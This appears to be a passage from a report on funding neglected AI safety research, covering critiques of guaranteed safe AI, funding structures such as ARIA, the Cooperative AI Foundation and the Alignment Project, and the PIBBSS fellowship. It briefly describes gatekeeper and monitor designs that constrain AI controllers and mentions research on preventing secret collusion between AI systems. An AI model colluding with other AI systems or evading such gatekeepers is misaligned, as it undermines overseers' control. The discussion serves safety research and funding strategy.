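This is good evidence that researchers may stay out of a field because of barriers as well as because it lacks merit, but it is much weaker evidence about guaranteed safe AI. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to sciences organised differently from biomedicine. The barriers to guaranteed safe AI are also different, because the work needs an unusual mix of training and there were few jobs in it. The subfields in the study were already productive, with an average of 76 papers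 each, so it can't show how often a field with almost no researchers is neglected for a good reason. ARIA still needed direct answers to the people who thought the agenda would fail.

If outsiders hesitate to enter a field that one person dominates, as the study suggests, a program built around a forceful founder could discourage the independent researchers it will eventually need.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

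Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a software-testing library that about a million developers use, is a well-qualified critic of the agenda. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds argues that the three-part design only moves the problem. Instead of showing directly that the AI is safe, its builders have to show that the world model matches reality, which may be just as hard. Formal guarantees for existing systems tend to cover only the software. For example, engineers proved that the onboard software for the Perseverance rover's Mars landing was free of certain bugs, but nobody proved that the rover would land safely.

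Nora Ammann, who now directs Safeguarded AI, argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be accurate without being exact. The tank model assumes only that demand stays between 0.1 and 0.3 metres a minute, and if that is true, the proof holds. Formal-methods researchers call such a model a sound overapproximation, because it includes everything that could happen and some things that couldn't. If a pipe bursts and the tank drains at 0.6 metres a minute, a monitor can detect that the level is falling faster than the model allows and switch control to a simpler backup.

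However, an overly cautious model can make a guarantee impossible. If the engineers widened the model's range to include burst pipes, the pump could no longer keep up with the worst case, and no controller would pass. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that anyone can find bounds for interesting systems that are both true and narrow enough to be useful, and adds that monitoring would be pointless if there were a guarantee. The point about monitoring seems unfair, since the guarantee depends on the model and the monitor checks whether the model still holds. But the doubt about useful bounds is serious, and only trying to find them for real systems can settle it.

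Whether a safety proof is feasible depends on exactly what it has to prove, as a dispute about DNA synthesis shows. Hatfield-Dodds criticised a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the founding paper, that synthesis machines should have to prove that the DNA they make is safe for humans. Biologists don't know enough to do this. Omohundro replied that they had meant a simpler requirement, that a machine provably refuse any sequence missing from an approved list. Engineers could plausibly build that, but the people who write the list would still have to judge which sequences are safe. The founding paper also proposes a system that would verify that a sequence's risk of harmful uses stays below a set limit, and an approved list doesn't answer the objection that biologists know too little to verify this.

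Dalrymple and colleagues reply more generally that an AI system that could reliably carry out a complicated and dangerous plan would have to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This may be right, but a model inside a neural network is of little use to auditors who can't read it.

### Can a specification capture what matters?

The tank's specification covers only the water level. A controller could switch the pump on and off every minute, wear out the motor and still have a valid certificate. An engineer would spot this and add a rule about switching. Writing a complete set of rules for a goal such as "never harm anyone" is much harder, because people disagree about the edge cases and an action's consequences depend on countless facts. A measurable stand-in for harm may work well until a capable AI system optimises against it and finds cases where the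 two differ.

Ammann's main reply is that specifications can be narrower than human values. They can list the states a particular system must never enter, and AI tools can generate surprising cases that expose missing rules. She also points out that most other approaches to AI safety have to describe good behaviour somehow, and that outsiders can at least read and dispute a written specification.

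These are good replies for a power grid, but Ammann concedes that they don't extend to chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain. Hatfield-Dodds objects that advocates use closed, well-understood domains to argue that the agenda is feasible, but justify its importance by the need for rigorous guarantees on advanced AI in general. Ammann answers that narrow systems could still protect power, water and software from attacks by people or by AI. That would be valuable, but it is a much smaller achievement than making the most capable AI systems safe for any use.

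### Do proofs scale?

This objection has two parts. One is that large neural networks are far too big to reason about. Hatfield-Dodds says this is already true of a model with a few billion parameters, and Ammann largely agrees, but she answers that nobody needs to prove anything about the inside of such a model. In the tank example, a small program could check each pump setting the AI proposes and allow it only if, in the worst case, a basic float switch could still take control a minute later. The proof then covers the program and the switch, no matter how large or opaque the AI is.

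The other part is human effort. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026) notes that verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. That is roughly 340 lines per person per year, which is far too slow for most of the software a country relies on.

In 2025 and 2026, AI made the objection about effort much weaker for ordinary software. On a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications, off-the-shelf models produced verified code for 82% of the tasks in one proof language, 44% in another and 27% in a third. In early 2026, the team behind Lean, a widely used proof language, had a general-purpose AI translate the compression library zlib into Lean and ended up with a proof that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data.

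Physical systems with neural controllers remain harder to verify. ARIA accepts in its 2026 thesis that it may be infeasible to prove directly that a neural network keeps a power grid stable. It hopes that AI can instead learn a compact mathematical function whose existence implies stability and that is much easier to check than to find.

In her earlier essay, Ammann answers one objection that AI would probably help with proofs, but would not help enough with models and specifications until it was already dangerous. Some of that danger has arrived. Ammann reports that Anthropic's models have found thousands of software vulnerabilities, so AI became useful for writing proofs at about the same time as it became useful to attackers.

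AI-written proofs don't answer the objections about world models and specifications. The requirement for zlib can be stated in one sentence and doesn't involve the physical world. A better prover would certify the tank's controller sooner, but the proof would be just as valid if the model omitted burst pipes or the specification omitted the motor. AI can help people look for such omissions, but that is a separate task from proving, and success at one is little evidence of success at the other. As proofs become easier to produce, errors in the model and the specification become the main cause of failure in verified systems.

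### Would AI companies adopt it?

Developers may not adopt a method even if it works. Hatfield-Dodds expects that explicit, verified software will not outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best, so somebody will still have to deal with the risks of unverified systems. A company that accepts strict limits could also lose customers to one that doesn't.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that much of the work has to be done only once. After experts have written a good world model and specification for a grid, checking a new controller against them should take fairly little work, whereas thorough testing has to start again with each new system. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposes instead to make it illegal to build artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds, much as it is illegal to sell a drug without them. Such a law would solve the problem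 of competition between companies under the same government, but it would require a political agreement that no research program can deliver.

AI-written proofs make verification cheaper, which weakens this objection for a company deciding whether to verify a single component, but they help much less with ARIA's larger ambition. The 2024 thesis measured the benefits of guaranteed systems as a share of what unconstrained AI could earn, and unconstrained AI has since become far more capable. By 2026 ARIA thought timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, and it shifted the programme towards protecting society's infrastructure.

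### What money could change, and when to stop

A funder could remove some of these obstacles by paying mathematicians to develop modelling languages that handle both kinds of uncertainty and by giving verification researchers a reason to spend several years on AI. It could also pay for demonstrations on real systems, which companies had little reason to fund while most experts expected the demonstrations to fail. Funding could not make "harm" a precise concept or get competing AI companies to accept limits. A funder starting now would also have less reason to pay for better proof search, which AI companies are improving anyway.

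The best argument for a program in 2024 was therefore that it could settle a disagreement. The experts O'Brien and colleagues surveyed were sharply divided, and Hatfield-Dodds wanted to see a demonstration. When informed people disagree that much, a few serious attempts can be worth making even if they fail. The case for immediately building a large, permanent community around the gatekeeper was weaker, because the community's value depended on claims nobody had tested.

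A program that exists to test claims needs to know what would count as failure. ARIA's 2024 thesis paired each of its three technical areas with a doubt and a demonstration. The last column below adds, for each area, a result that could reasonably count against continuing.

| Technical area (2024 numbering) | Doubt | Planned demonstration | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TA1, scaffolding | Nobody can formally specify safety in the real world | Experts who aren't mathematicians use a tool to write models and specifications of their own systems | Independent engineers keep finding serious omissions after several revisions |
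| TA2, machine learning | A provably safe system couldn't compete | In simulation, a verified controller outperforms uncertified ones and copes better with adverse events | The proven bounds are too loose to be useful, or the controller performs clearly worse |
| TA3, applications | Nobody would use it | An organisation runs a verified system in its real operations | Operators turn the system down after seeing it work |

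These results would have different consequences. If operators refuse a system that works, the funder could stop paying for applications but keep funding the theory, which a regulator might want later. If experts can't write adequate models, the whole approach is in doubt for physical systems, because every proof about them depends on a model.

Before the first grant, the funder should attach numbers and a date to each result and ask a sceptic to agree that the test is fair. The test should also involve a physical system, such as a power grid. Otherwise a program could meet its targets with verified software alone, which AI has made much easier to produce, without testing whether anyone can model a physical system well enough to trust the proof.

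## Choosing who runs the program and how long the money is promised

After deciding to back an agenda, a funder has to choose who will run the program. The choice limits what the program can offer, because an organisation with only a year of funding left can't responsibly promise a recruit three years of salary.

ARIA's Safeguarded AI is a fixed-term program inside a state agency. PIBBSS is a nonprofit that raises money each year. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity, started with a donor's promise of $15 million. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, pays outside academics through a fund called the Alignment Project.

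| Form | Who decides | How long the money is secure | Whom it can recruit | How it can end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State agency with a fixed-term program | One programme director, within a budget the agency approves | The program's term, often several years | Teams at universities, companies and nonprofits | The term runs out, or the agency cancels the program |
| Nonprofit that raises money each year | Its own staff, as far as donors agree | Until the next fundraising round | People who can live on a short stipend, with or without a university post | One or two large donors stop giving |
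| Foundation with money committed at the start | Trustees and senior staff | Until it has spent the commitment | Professors and students who need support for several years | It spends the money and finds no new donor |
| Public institute that funds outside academics | Staff shortlist, then a panel and a board choose | The current round | Established researchers with an employer | The institute doesn't open another round |

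These terms are typical, but individual organisations can do better or worse. FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that it had secured more than $30 million in commitments from several funders during 2025. A nonprofit with several funders may be safer than a state program that has lost its political backing.

### The Cooperative AI Foundation

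The Cooperative AI Foundation began in May 2021 with a commitment from the Center on Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit. The donor is now called Macroscopic Ventures, according to the EA Forum's *Cooperative AI Foundation* entry. Cooperative AI researchers study how AI systems can work well with people and one another, and how to prevent harmful dealings between them, such as secret collusion.

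The foundation called its money an endowment but hasn't used it like one. An endowment usually pays out little more than its investment returns. At 4% a year, $15 million would yield $600,000, a little over a quarter of what the foundation spent in 2024. The Charity Commission's *Financial history Cooperative AI Foundation* lists no endowment income, but it does list donations of £2.42 million in 2022, £1.95 million in 2023 and £2.36 million in 2024. This looks like a donor paying a pledge in instalments, although other donors may have contributed.

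Over those three years the foundation took in about £2.6 million more than it spent. At the 2024 rate of spending, £1.73 million a year, that surplus alone would cover its costs for about 18 months. The whole $15 million, roughly £12 million, would last nearly seven years at that rate, long enough to support a student through most of a doctorate without asking a donor again.

A donor who commits money in advance gives up some control over it, but Macroscopic Ventures has kept some influence. Jesse Clifton, one of its grantmakers, became a trustee of the Cooperative AI Foundation in June 2025, according to the foundation's *Trustees' Report for the Year Ended 31 December 2024* (2024). The other trustees include senior scientists at Microsoft and Google DeepMind.

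By December 2024 the Cooperative AI Foundation (2024) had listed twelve research grants worth about $3.1 million in total, all to people at universities. A $500,000 grant helped Vincent Conitzer set up a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University to study the game theory of cooperation between AI systems. Another, of £166,370, let Jakob Foerster's new laboratory at Oxford add its first postdoctoral researcher. Most grants ran for one to three years, but the one to Carnegie Mellon ran for about four.

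The foundation started a doctoral fellowship in 2025 with 16 students. *Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2025) reports 177 applications, but Tilli (2025) gives 150 in *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report*. For 2026, the foundation chose 14 fellows from 240 applications (*Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*, 2026). All of them receive money for computing and conferences. The highest-ranked also receive up to $40,000 a year towards living costs, for up to three years.

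It also runs a yearly summer school, which had more than 65 participants in 2025 and 45 in 2026. In early 2026 it helped pay for a three-month fellowship in Cape Town that accepted about one in a hundred applicants. AI Safety South Africa ran the fellowship with ten researchers, using a method adapted from PIBBSS. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*, two other funders contributed.

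Tilli acknowledges that most of these numbers measure activity and explains that many of the grants are too recent to judge. Growth in applications for a paid fellowship is also weak evidence that people would join without the money. More encouragingly, at least three of the 14 fellows chosen for 2026 are supervised by earlier recipients of the foundation's grants, including two by Foerster at Oxford. If earlier recipients are now training others, the community has begun to do some of its own recruiting, although the program still pays part of the cost.

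In June 2026 the foundation opened a call for proposals worth up to $10 million, equal to two thirds of its founding commitment. Its partners are Schmidt Sciences (a philanthropic funder), Google DeepMind and ARIA, with support from Google's charitable arm. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) offers grants of up to $300,000 or up to $1 million for research on the risks of many AI agents interacting. The call shows that other funders now want to pay for research close to the agenda, but not that they would pay for the foundation's staff, fellowships or schools if Macroscopic Ventures stopped. The trustees seem to have worried about this too, since their advertisement for a first chief executive, *Chief Executive Officer* (2026), listed "building a diversified funding base" among the duties.

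Cooperative AI also had an easier start than most unpopular agendas. Game theory and multi-agent machine learning already had professors, journals and doctoral students, so a grant could redirect part of an existing laboratory's work. A funder with the same $15 million for agent foundations would have far fewer laboratories to redirect and would have to pay more researchers' full salaries.

### The Alignment Project

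The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million. Its nine partners included ARIA, the Canadian AI Safety Institute and Anthropic. Six more joined in February 2026, including Microsoft and OpenAI, which contributed £5.6 million. That brought the total to £27 million, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Former institute staff have since called it a £30 million project.

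The first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60 projects in eight countries. If the whole £27 million went to these projects, the average grant was about £450,000.

The project tries to attract people who have never worked on AI safety. The UK government's call, *The Alignment Project*, invited applications from researchers who were only starting to explore the subject. The funded projects cover fields including mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. For example, Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are economists who study how rules and information affect people's incentives. They and their colleagues are applying that theory to AI systems, including what a system should remember about its users. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method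 whose results should follow a known probability distribution, which might make it easier to predict what a model will learn.

To help such people, the institute gave each shortlisted applicant a research sponsor, a staff member who knew the alignment literature and spent several weeks improving the proposal with them. Sponsors also keep in touch with winning projects, typically through monthly calls. This gives a theorist new to AI safety some of what a good supervisor would provide.

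However, sixty projects in different disciplines don't make a community around one agenda. An economist and a physicist with grants from the same fund may share no research question and have no reason to read each other's papers. Someone building an unpopular agenda would do better to treat a fund like this as a possible second source of money for researchers who are already interested.

Relying on the next round would also be risky. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced that applications would reopen that summer. By August it had told applicants, on its page *The Alignment Project*, that it was unlikely to run a similar program in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. A researcher who began a twelve-month project in early 2026 and planned to reapply that summer would have had to find another funder.

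Several members of the team that ran the project have left to start Resolution, a large nonprofit for alignment research. They include Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, who wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that he left for family reasons. There is no public evidence that these departures caused the change of plan.

### What a researcher risks by joining

Suppose a program offers one year of funding to a tenured economist and to someone who has just finished a doctorate. The economist risks publishing fewer papers that year in the journals that economics departments value, but still has a salary and can return to earlier research if the work goes badly. The new PhD has no salary to return to and must start applying for jobs almost at once, because universities usually hire many months before a job starts. At that point, the new PhD has no results from the new agenda to show.

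A three-year post changes the second decision much more than the first. It gives the new PhD perhaps two years of work before the next job search. Given the learning periods that Bettencourt and colleagues estimated, one year is almost never enough in a difficult subject, and even three may not be.

Promises of renewal are a poor substitute for a multi-year commitment. If a program renews four stipends out of five each year, a recruit has a 64% chance of reaching the end of the third year (0.8 × 0.8). A cautious person with another offer might reasonably decline. Someone who accepts has a strong incentive to pick a problem that will produce a paper by the ninth month, which is how Bob keeps his funding in Wentworth's thought experiment. Short contracts can therefore weaken an agenda's hardest research even if every recruit stays.

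The Alignment Project's terms suit the tenured economist much better. In *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute recommended that projects last 6 to 24 months, but only 4 to 6 months if the institute pays for them directly. The second range is probably shorter because the government's financial year ends on 31 March, about four months after projects were expected to start, around the end of November.

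Other conditions also favour people with secure jobs:

- The lead applicant must have an employment contract with the host institution for the whole grant, which excludes most doctoral students.
- The grant can pay a doctoral student for work on the project, but it isn't meant to cover a full four-year doctorate.
- The institute doesn't pay for training, because it expects teams to have the necessary skills already.
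- It normally pays monthly in arrears, which a university can manage more easily than a small nonprofit.
- If the researcher moves to another university, the agreement ends.

A professor with such a grant can hire a postdoctoral researcher for at most about two years, minus the time spent hiring. Most of the risk falls on the postdoc rather than the professor. At a webinar, one prospective applicant objected that projects had to start so soon after the funding decision that there was no time to recruit anybody. The institute replied that applicants could allow for recruitment in their timetable.

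Most fellows in the Cooperative AI Foundation's doctoral fellowship already have a place at a university, and the foundation adds money and contacts. If the foundation closed, most of them could probably still finish their doctorates. This is a cheap way to support young researchers, but it works only where supervisors are willing to take students on the topic. If an agenda has no supervisors, the organisation running the program has to offer jobs itself, and it needs to have secured money for at least as long as the contracts last.

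### One director or a committee

A committee is more likely than a single director to reject an unpopular agenda. Suppose 30% of qualified experts think an agenda deserves money. A director picked at random from all qualified experts would back it 30% of the time, but a randomly picked panel of five, deciding by majority, would back it only 16% of the time. The panel would back an agenda that 70% of experts favour 84% of the time. A majority vote therefore strengthens whatever opinion is already common, which is useful when that opinion is right. Real panel members also talk to each other, so one eloquent supporter or doubter could change the result.

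The Alignment Project's rules are stricter in one respect than a majority vote on overall merit, because proposals must pass all five criteria, including feasibility. This is sensible for a public fund with 800 applications, but many experts specifically doubt the feasibility of an agenda like guaranteed safe AI.

A director can also commission projects that depend on one another. Guaranteed safe AI needs a language for writing world models and a verifier that can read it. A committee that scores proposals one at a time might fund an excellent verifier but no language for it to read. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, Safeguarded AI has brought together experts in category theory (an abstract branch of mathematics), formal verification and how new technology fits into society, who would otherwise have had little reason to work together. A single director can change direction without waiting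 for a panel to agree, as ARIA did with its 2026 thesis.

The danger is that every project then depends on the director's judgement. If the director is wrong about a central assumption, the projects fail together, and recruits who depend on the director for their salaries have a reason to keep their doubts to themselves. The director may also leave. Safeguarded AI has already survived one change of director, but few programs for a tiny agenda will have a successor as well prepared as Nora Ammann was. A committee protects against the first danger better than the second, because it can choose among proposals only if somebody organises the next round.

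Resolution plans a compromise in which a handful of research directors will each have substantial autonomy over the direction, culture and hiring in their own area, but will all report to Irving. Several directors with different ideas are less likely to be wrong in the same way. But at first they will all depend on one source of money, Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs.

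The Cooperative AI Foundation worked for five years without a chief executive. Its trustees then advertised for someone with a vision for the next five, and appointed Brigit Goebelbecker, who started in October 2026. *CAIF Appoints First CEO* (Fernández Ashman, 2026) reports that she came from a strategy post at the UK AI Security Institute. Lewis Hammond remains research director, so Goebelbecker, who raises the money, and Hammond, who knows the science best, will have to agree on the agenda's direction.

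A single director is probably the better choice at the start for a small agenda that most experts doubt, because a committee may never approve the first grant. But the director shouldn't also decide whether the program has worked. Similarly, at the UK AI Security Institute, the sponsor who helps write a proposal can't sit on the panel that assesses it. A funder could apply this rule to the whole program by letting the director choose the projects and asking outsiders, including at least one sceptic, to judge the results against the tests set before the first grant.

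| Circumstance | Form that fits best | What to arrange before starting |
|---|---|---|
| Experts disagree sharply, and an expensive demonstration could settle the question | State agency with a fixed term and one director | Outsiders who will judge the demonstration, and a deputy who could take over |
| The likely recruits are new PhDs who need jobs | Foundation with committed money | Enough money to cover every contract to its end, and an early search for a second donor |
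| Suitable people already have university posts in neighbouring subjects | Public institute that funds outside academics | Other money for their students and for work after the first round |
| Nobody knows yet whether suitable people exist or would be interested | Nonprofit that raises money each year and offers short fellowships | A reserve large enough to give recruits several months' notice |

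## Recruiting from other disciplines and keeping the recruits: PIBBSS

When Nora Ammann and a colleague known as TJ founded PIBBSS in 2021, nobody knew how many researchers from other disciplines would want to work on alignment, or how useful they would be. The Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund, gave $305,000 for a first summer. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues write in *December 2021* that the fund based its decision mainly on the strength of the mentors who wanted to take part. Its main worry was that people with little background in AI safety might leave after the summer, but it made the grant partly to learn how many would stay.

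### What other disciplines could contribute

Several sciences study intelligent behavior in systems that no engineer designed, such as brains, insect colonies and markets. PIBBSS bet that some of this knowledge would apply to AI, as long as researchers kept track of where the comparison fails.

Matthew Lutz, a 2023 fellow, had studied the collective behaviour of predatory army ants. A colony can do things that no single ant can, and Lutz ran experiments to see whether a group of language models might develop abilities that one more powerful model lacks.

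Gabriel Weil, an assistant professor of law, worked on how courts could make AI developers pay for the risks they create. Ordinary damages give a company little reason to avoid a disaster too large for it to pay for or insure against. Weil proposed combining strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even if it took reasonable care, with punitive damages, which would let a court respond to a smaller harm by also charging the developer for the risk of a larger one.

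One fellow from the same year, however, concluded that some computational neuroscience methods might not yield anything useful for interpretability.

In the 2022 cohort, recruiting from other disciplines seemed to work best for theoretical projects. About half of the cohort's projects were theoretical, on what agents are, how complex systems adapt or how minds work. The organisers estimated that roughly half of these gained momentum. Projects on the foundations of prosaic alignment, which means aligning systems built with current machine-learning methods, had more uneven results, and mentors were less excited about them afterwards.

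PIBBSS attributed the difference to vocabulary. A philosopher and an agent-foundations researcher may both know decision theory, but someone who wants to apply evolutionary biology to neural network training first has to work out what in the network corresponds to an organism or to selection. The prosaic projects that succeeded mostly came from fellows who already knew some machine learning.

This counts somewhat against the bet, because PIBBSS acknowledges that the theoretical projects would affect real AI systems only indirectly, for example by helping people predict what AI will do. The disciplines seem to transfer most easily to the work furthest from practice. But the two groups contain only nine and five projects, so the difference could be due to chance.

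### Selection, reading and mentoring

In 2022, 121 people applied. About 60 went on to a work task and about 40 to an interview, and 20 accepted a place, roughly one in six applicants. For the winter of 2026–27, PIBBSS (2026) asked for a CV and a personal statement of 600 to 800 words, but applicants didn't need a project in mind. Those who pass this stage develop a project proposal and find a mentor during further rounds of interviews. Developing the project during selection suits outsiders, who often can't tell yet which questions in AI safety are open, but it takes a lot of staff time per applicant.

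Accepted fellows then have to learn the subject. Of the 20 in 2022, six had almost no exposure to AI risk, ten knew of it but had not followed the technical discussions, and four had followed them. PIBBSS ran a six-week reading group for them before the fellowship began. The 12 weeks of research that followed included two retreats, a talk roughly every two weeks and weekly check-ins.

Each fellow normally works with an experienced alignment researcher. Such mentors are scarce, and a program that needs one for every newcomer can't grow faster than their number. In 2023 some mentors took two fellows, and a handful of fellows worked without a mentor because the organisers liked their plans and had good evidence that they could work independently. Nora Ammann and Dušan Nešić, who ran that year's fellowship with the equivalent of one and a half full-time staff, thought this had worked well (Nora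 and Dusan, 2024, *Retrospective*).

### The cohorts, and who judged them

| Cohort | Fellows | Where they worked | Terms and changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 20, with 14 mentors | Optional shared office in Prague | $3,000 a month |
| 2023 | 18, with 11 mentors | Six weeks remotely, then six in Prague | About three more years of research experience on average |
| 2024 | 12, one of them part-time | London, for all three months | More senior again; a dedicated fellowship director |
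| 2025 | – | – | A new track for cooperative AI |
| Summer 2026 | – | London | $4,000 a month and help with housing |
| Winter 2026–27 | About 20 planned | Cape Town | $3,000 a month, accommodation, workday meals and a return flight |

The first three cohorts had 50 people in total. By mid-2026 PIBBSS counted more than 73 alumni, so at least 23 joined later, probably most of them in 2025.

After the first summer, the organisers estimated that 6 to 10 of the 20 fellows had made interesting progress on promising research. They also estimated that 11 to 15 had gained significant exposure to AI risk, and that the fellowship had made a significant difference to 12 who might otherwise never have worked on it. The organisers were assessing their own program while applying for money to repeat it, but they also published a detailed list of its failures, which makes their estimates somewhat easier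 to believe.

Mentors could judge the research more directly. Of the 14 mentors in 2022, ten answered a survey. Six said that mentoring had been a better use of their time than what they would otherwise have done, and two said it had been about equally good. PIBBSS reported that in 2024, six of eight mentors rated their project's outcome at 7 out of 10 or higher, and eight of nine said they were at least somewhat likely to mentor again. These answers are good evidence that the fellowship was worth the mentors' time, but they are weaker evidence that the research will matter to anyone else, because mentors chose to take part and many had helped to choose the project.

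### What went wrong and what PIBBSS changed

The organisers thought the shortage of finished work was perhaps the main weakness of the 2022 fellowship. Fellows had learned and made progress, but many had nothing to show others by September.

This was partly because fellows still had careers in their own disciplines. A postdoc in biology needs papers that biologists respect, which take longer than three months. The organisers would have preferred quick posts on alignment research forums, so that others could criticise the work early. They also found that academic obligations could reduce the time fellows gave to the project and influence their choice of topic.

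In 2023 PIBBSS therefore required fellows to write three reports, at the start, middle and end of the fellowship. Each report covered the project's goal and plan, how the work could reduce risk, how the project might fail and what the fellow had done so far. The fellowship closed with a public symposium that drew about 170 visitors. All but one of the 18 fellows submitted written work. Nora and Dusan were considerably more excited about the results than they had been the year before.

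They gave the reports some of the credit. But the fellows were also more experienced and spent half the summer in one office, so nobody can tell how much each change helped. An organiser with money for only one of these changes should probably start with the reports, because they cost almost nothing.

The conflict with academic careers continued. After 2022 the organisers planned to be more careful about accepting people with competing incentives, yet later cohorts had more postdocs and professors, who usually have more such incentives. PIBBSS seems instead to have moved closer to academic habits, and by 2024 it regarded having more publication-ready work as an improvement. This probably makes it easier for fellows to stay, since a published paper also counts in their home discipline. But other alignment researchers may have to wait longer to see and criticise the work.

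PIBBSS had also taught too little machine learning. For 2023, it planned to add teaching on machine-learning algorithms and interpretability. Later it paired senior theorists with experienced research engineers, who knew how to run experiments quickly and write code that others could reuse. The problem had eased by 2024, when more projects dealt with current AI systems, but feedback that year still included a request for more technical help with experiments.

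PIBBSS had less success in recruiting people who study institutions. The 2022 fellowship attracted many philosophers, physicists and brain scientists, but few applicants from legal theory, political theory or institutional economics. Most of the 2023 projects, though not Weil's, still concerned natural rather than social systems. Nora and Dusan said they had simply been more successful with people and communities in subjects such as neuroscience and evolutionary theory. A program that recruits through its network tends to find more people like those it already has, so reaching political theorists would probably require a few respected ones to recruit others.

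Fellows with little research experience struggled in 2022 because they needed more structure than the program provided. PIBBSS became less willing to accept people below graduate level, which is one reason the later cohorts were more senior.

### Where the recruits went

A summer fellowship is far too short for most newcomers to master a second field. In January 2024, PIBBSS began hosting affiliates, full-time researchers it supports for about six months at a time. PIBBSS reported six affiliates in its appeal for donations. When it opened applications for the 2025 fellowship, it said it was hosting three researchers in six-month programs and looking for money to offer longer posts.

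The best-known affiliate is Adam Shai, a neuroscientist who had spent more than a decade studying how brains produce intelligent behaviour. In 2024, Shai and colleagues published *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*. Transformers are the kind of neural network behind today's language models, and the residual stream is the set of numbers a transformer passes from layer to layer.

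Suppose a machine is always in one of two hidden states and prints a letter every second. An observer who sees only the letters can use them to work out how probable each state is. Those probabilities are the observer's belief state, and each new letter changes them. Shai and colleagues found that a trained transformer's internal activity contains a map of the belief states an ideal observer would have.

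This lets interpretability researchers predict, from the data alone, what structure they should find inside a network. The underlying theory, computational mechanics, came from physicists who study how much information about a system's past is needed to predict its future. Shai later founded Simplex, a research organisation that pursues this approach, and agreed to supervise scholars at MATS.

It is uncertain how much of this PIBBSS caused. PIBBSS says its research director, a former research engineer, greatly improved the quality and speed of Shai's experiments, and Shai called PIBBSS probably the best research experience of his career so far. But Ammann acknowledged that the ideas were already fairly mature when PIBBSS began to support them. PIBBSS probably helped a promising agenda develop faster, and the agenda might have existed without it.

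Yevgeny Liokumovich, an assistant professor of mathematics at the University of Toronto, joined PIBBSS as a fellow in 2024 to work on singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that some researchers use to study how neural networks generalise. He planned to direct his students towards the subject. If he does, and the university pays them, they will count as independent recruits.

Agustín Martínez Suñé, another 2024 fellow, combined language models with automated planning to give measurable safety guarantees for AI agents. The fellowship led directly to a postdoctoral offer, and he began setting up a scholarship program for AI safety in Argentina. His project's aims were close to those of ARIA's Safeguarded AI, whose first director, David Dalrymple, had mentored PIBBSS fellows.

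Ammann directed PIBBSS until spring 2024, then moved to ARIA herself as a technical specialist on Safeguarded AI. She stayed on as president of the PIBBSS board, while Lucas Teixeira took charge of research and Nešić of operations. PIBBSS has since run several more cohorts and started new programs, so it could evidently continue without its founder running it day to day.

PIBBSS, now called Principles of Intelligence, has also started to offer longer positions. It advertised two-year postdocs with the Fields Institute, a mathematics institute in Toronto, at 70,000 to 90,000 Canadian dollars a year. A joint residency with Iliad has grown into two programs of Iliad's own, according to Principles of Intelligence's *Iliad Intensive + Iliad Fellowship*.

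None of this yet answers the Long-Term Future Fund's question about how many fellows would stay. In 2022 the organisers thought it was too early to tell, but a year later they were pleasantly surprised by how many remained committed to AI safety. PIBBSS names alumni at Anthropic, OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute and several universities, but calculating a retention rate would also require counting the fellows who went back to their old subjects. A high rate could partly reflect who applied, so comparing fellows with rejected applicants would be more informative.

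### Did PIBBSS drift towards popular work?

In 2024 Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, gave PIBBSS $25,000 through Manifund, a platform where donors let chosen individuals decide on grants. He explained the decision in a comment on PIBBSS's funding appeal.

Kidd mainly argues that PIBBSS is a kind of insurance. Much of the basic research it supports has a low chance of succeeding, but some of it might be critical if alignment proves harder than expected, for example if people can't rely on AI systems to do the alignment research for them. AI companies and MATS already support more practical work, so a small amount of money for neglected ideas improves the field's portfolio.

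One sceptic replied that developers would probably ignore good theoretical work if easier methods were available. On that view, theory helps only if developers will wait for it or AI progress slows. This is a serious objection to relying on agent foundations, but it applies less to work like Shai's, which researchers can already use on existing models.

Kidd also valued PIBBSS for training what MATS staff call "Connectors", people who link theory with experiments and sometimes start new agendas. He estimated that this training takes 12 to 24 months. MATS lasts ten weeks, with an optional four-month extension. This argument supports the affiliate program more than the fellowship, which is only about two weeks longer than the basic MATS program.

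He worried most that PIBBSS might be moving away from unusual research and towards mainstream interpretability. He thought this would make fundraising easier, but the field would lose a home for strange ideas. He also hadn't examined how PIBBSS chose its fellows, and urged it to publish its methods so that others could criticise them.

Ammann agreed that the emphasis had changed and defended the change. After two years she hadn't been entirely happy with the concrete results. She had seen many intriguing theories lead nowhere because the researchers didn't have to test them against a real system. She wanted roughly 10 to 15% of a cohort to do empirical machine learning, and would have started to worry if the share rose above 20%.

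Teixeira said PIBBSS still aimed at new concepts and that the fellowship shouldn't be limited to his preference for quick experiments. Another commenter doubted that Darwin, Carnot or Shannon had depended on quick feedback, and asked whether PIBBSS would have admitted them. Teixeira thought it would, and suggested that Carnot and Shannon had learned a lot from the practical engineering of their day.

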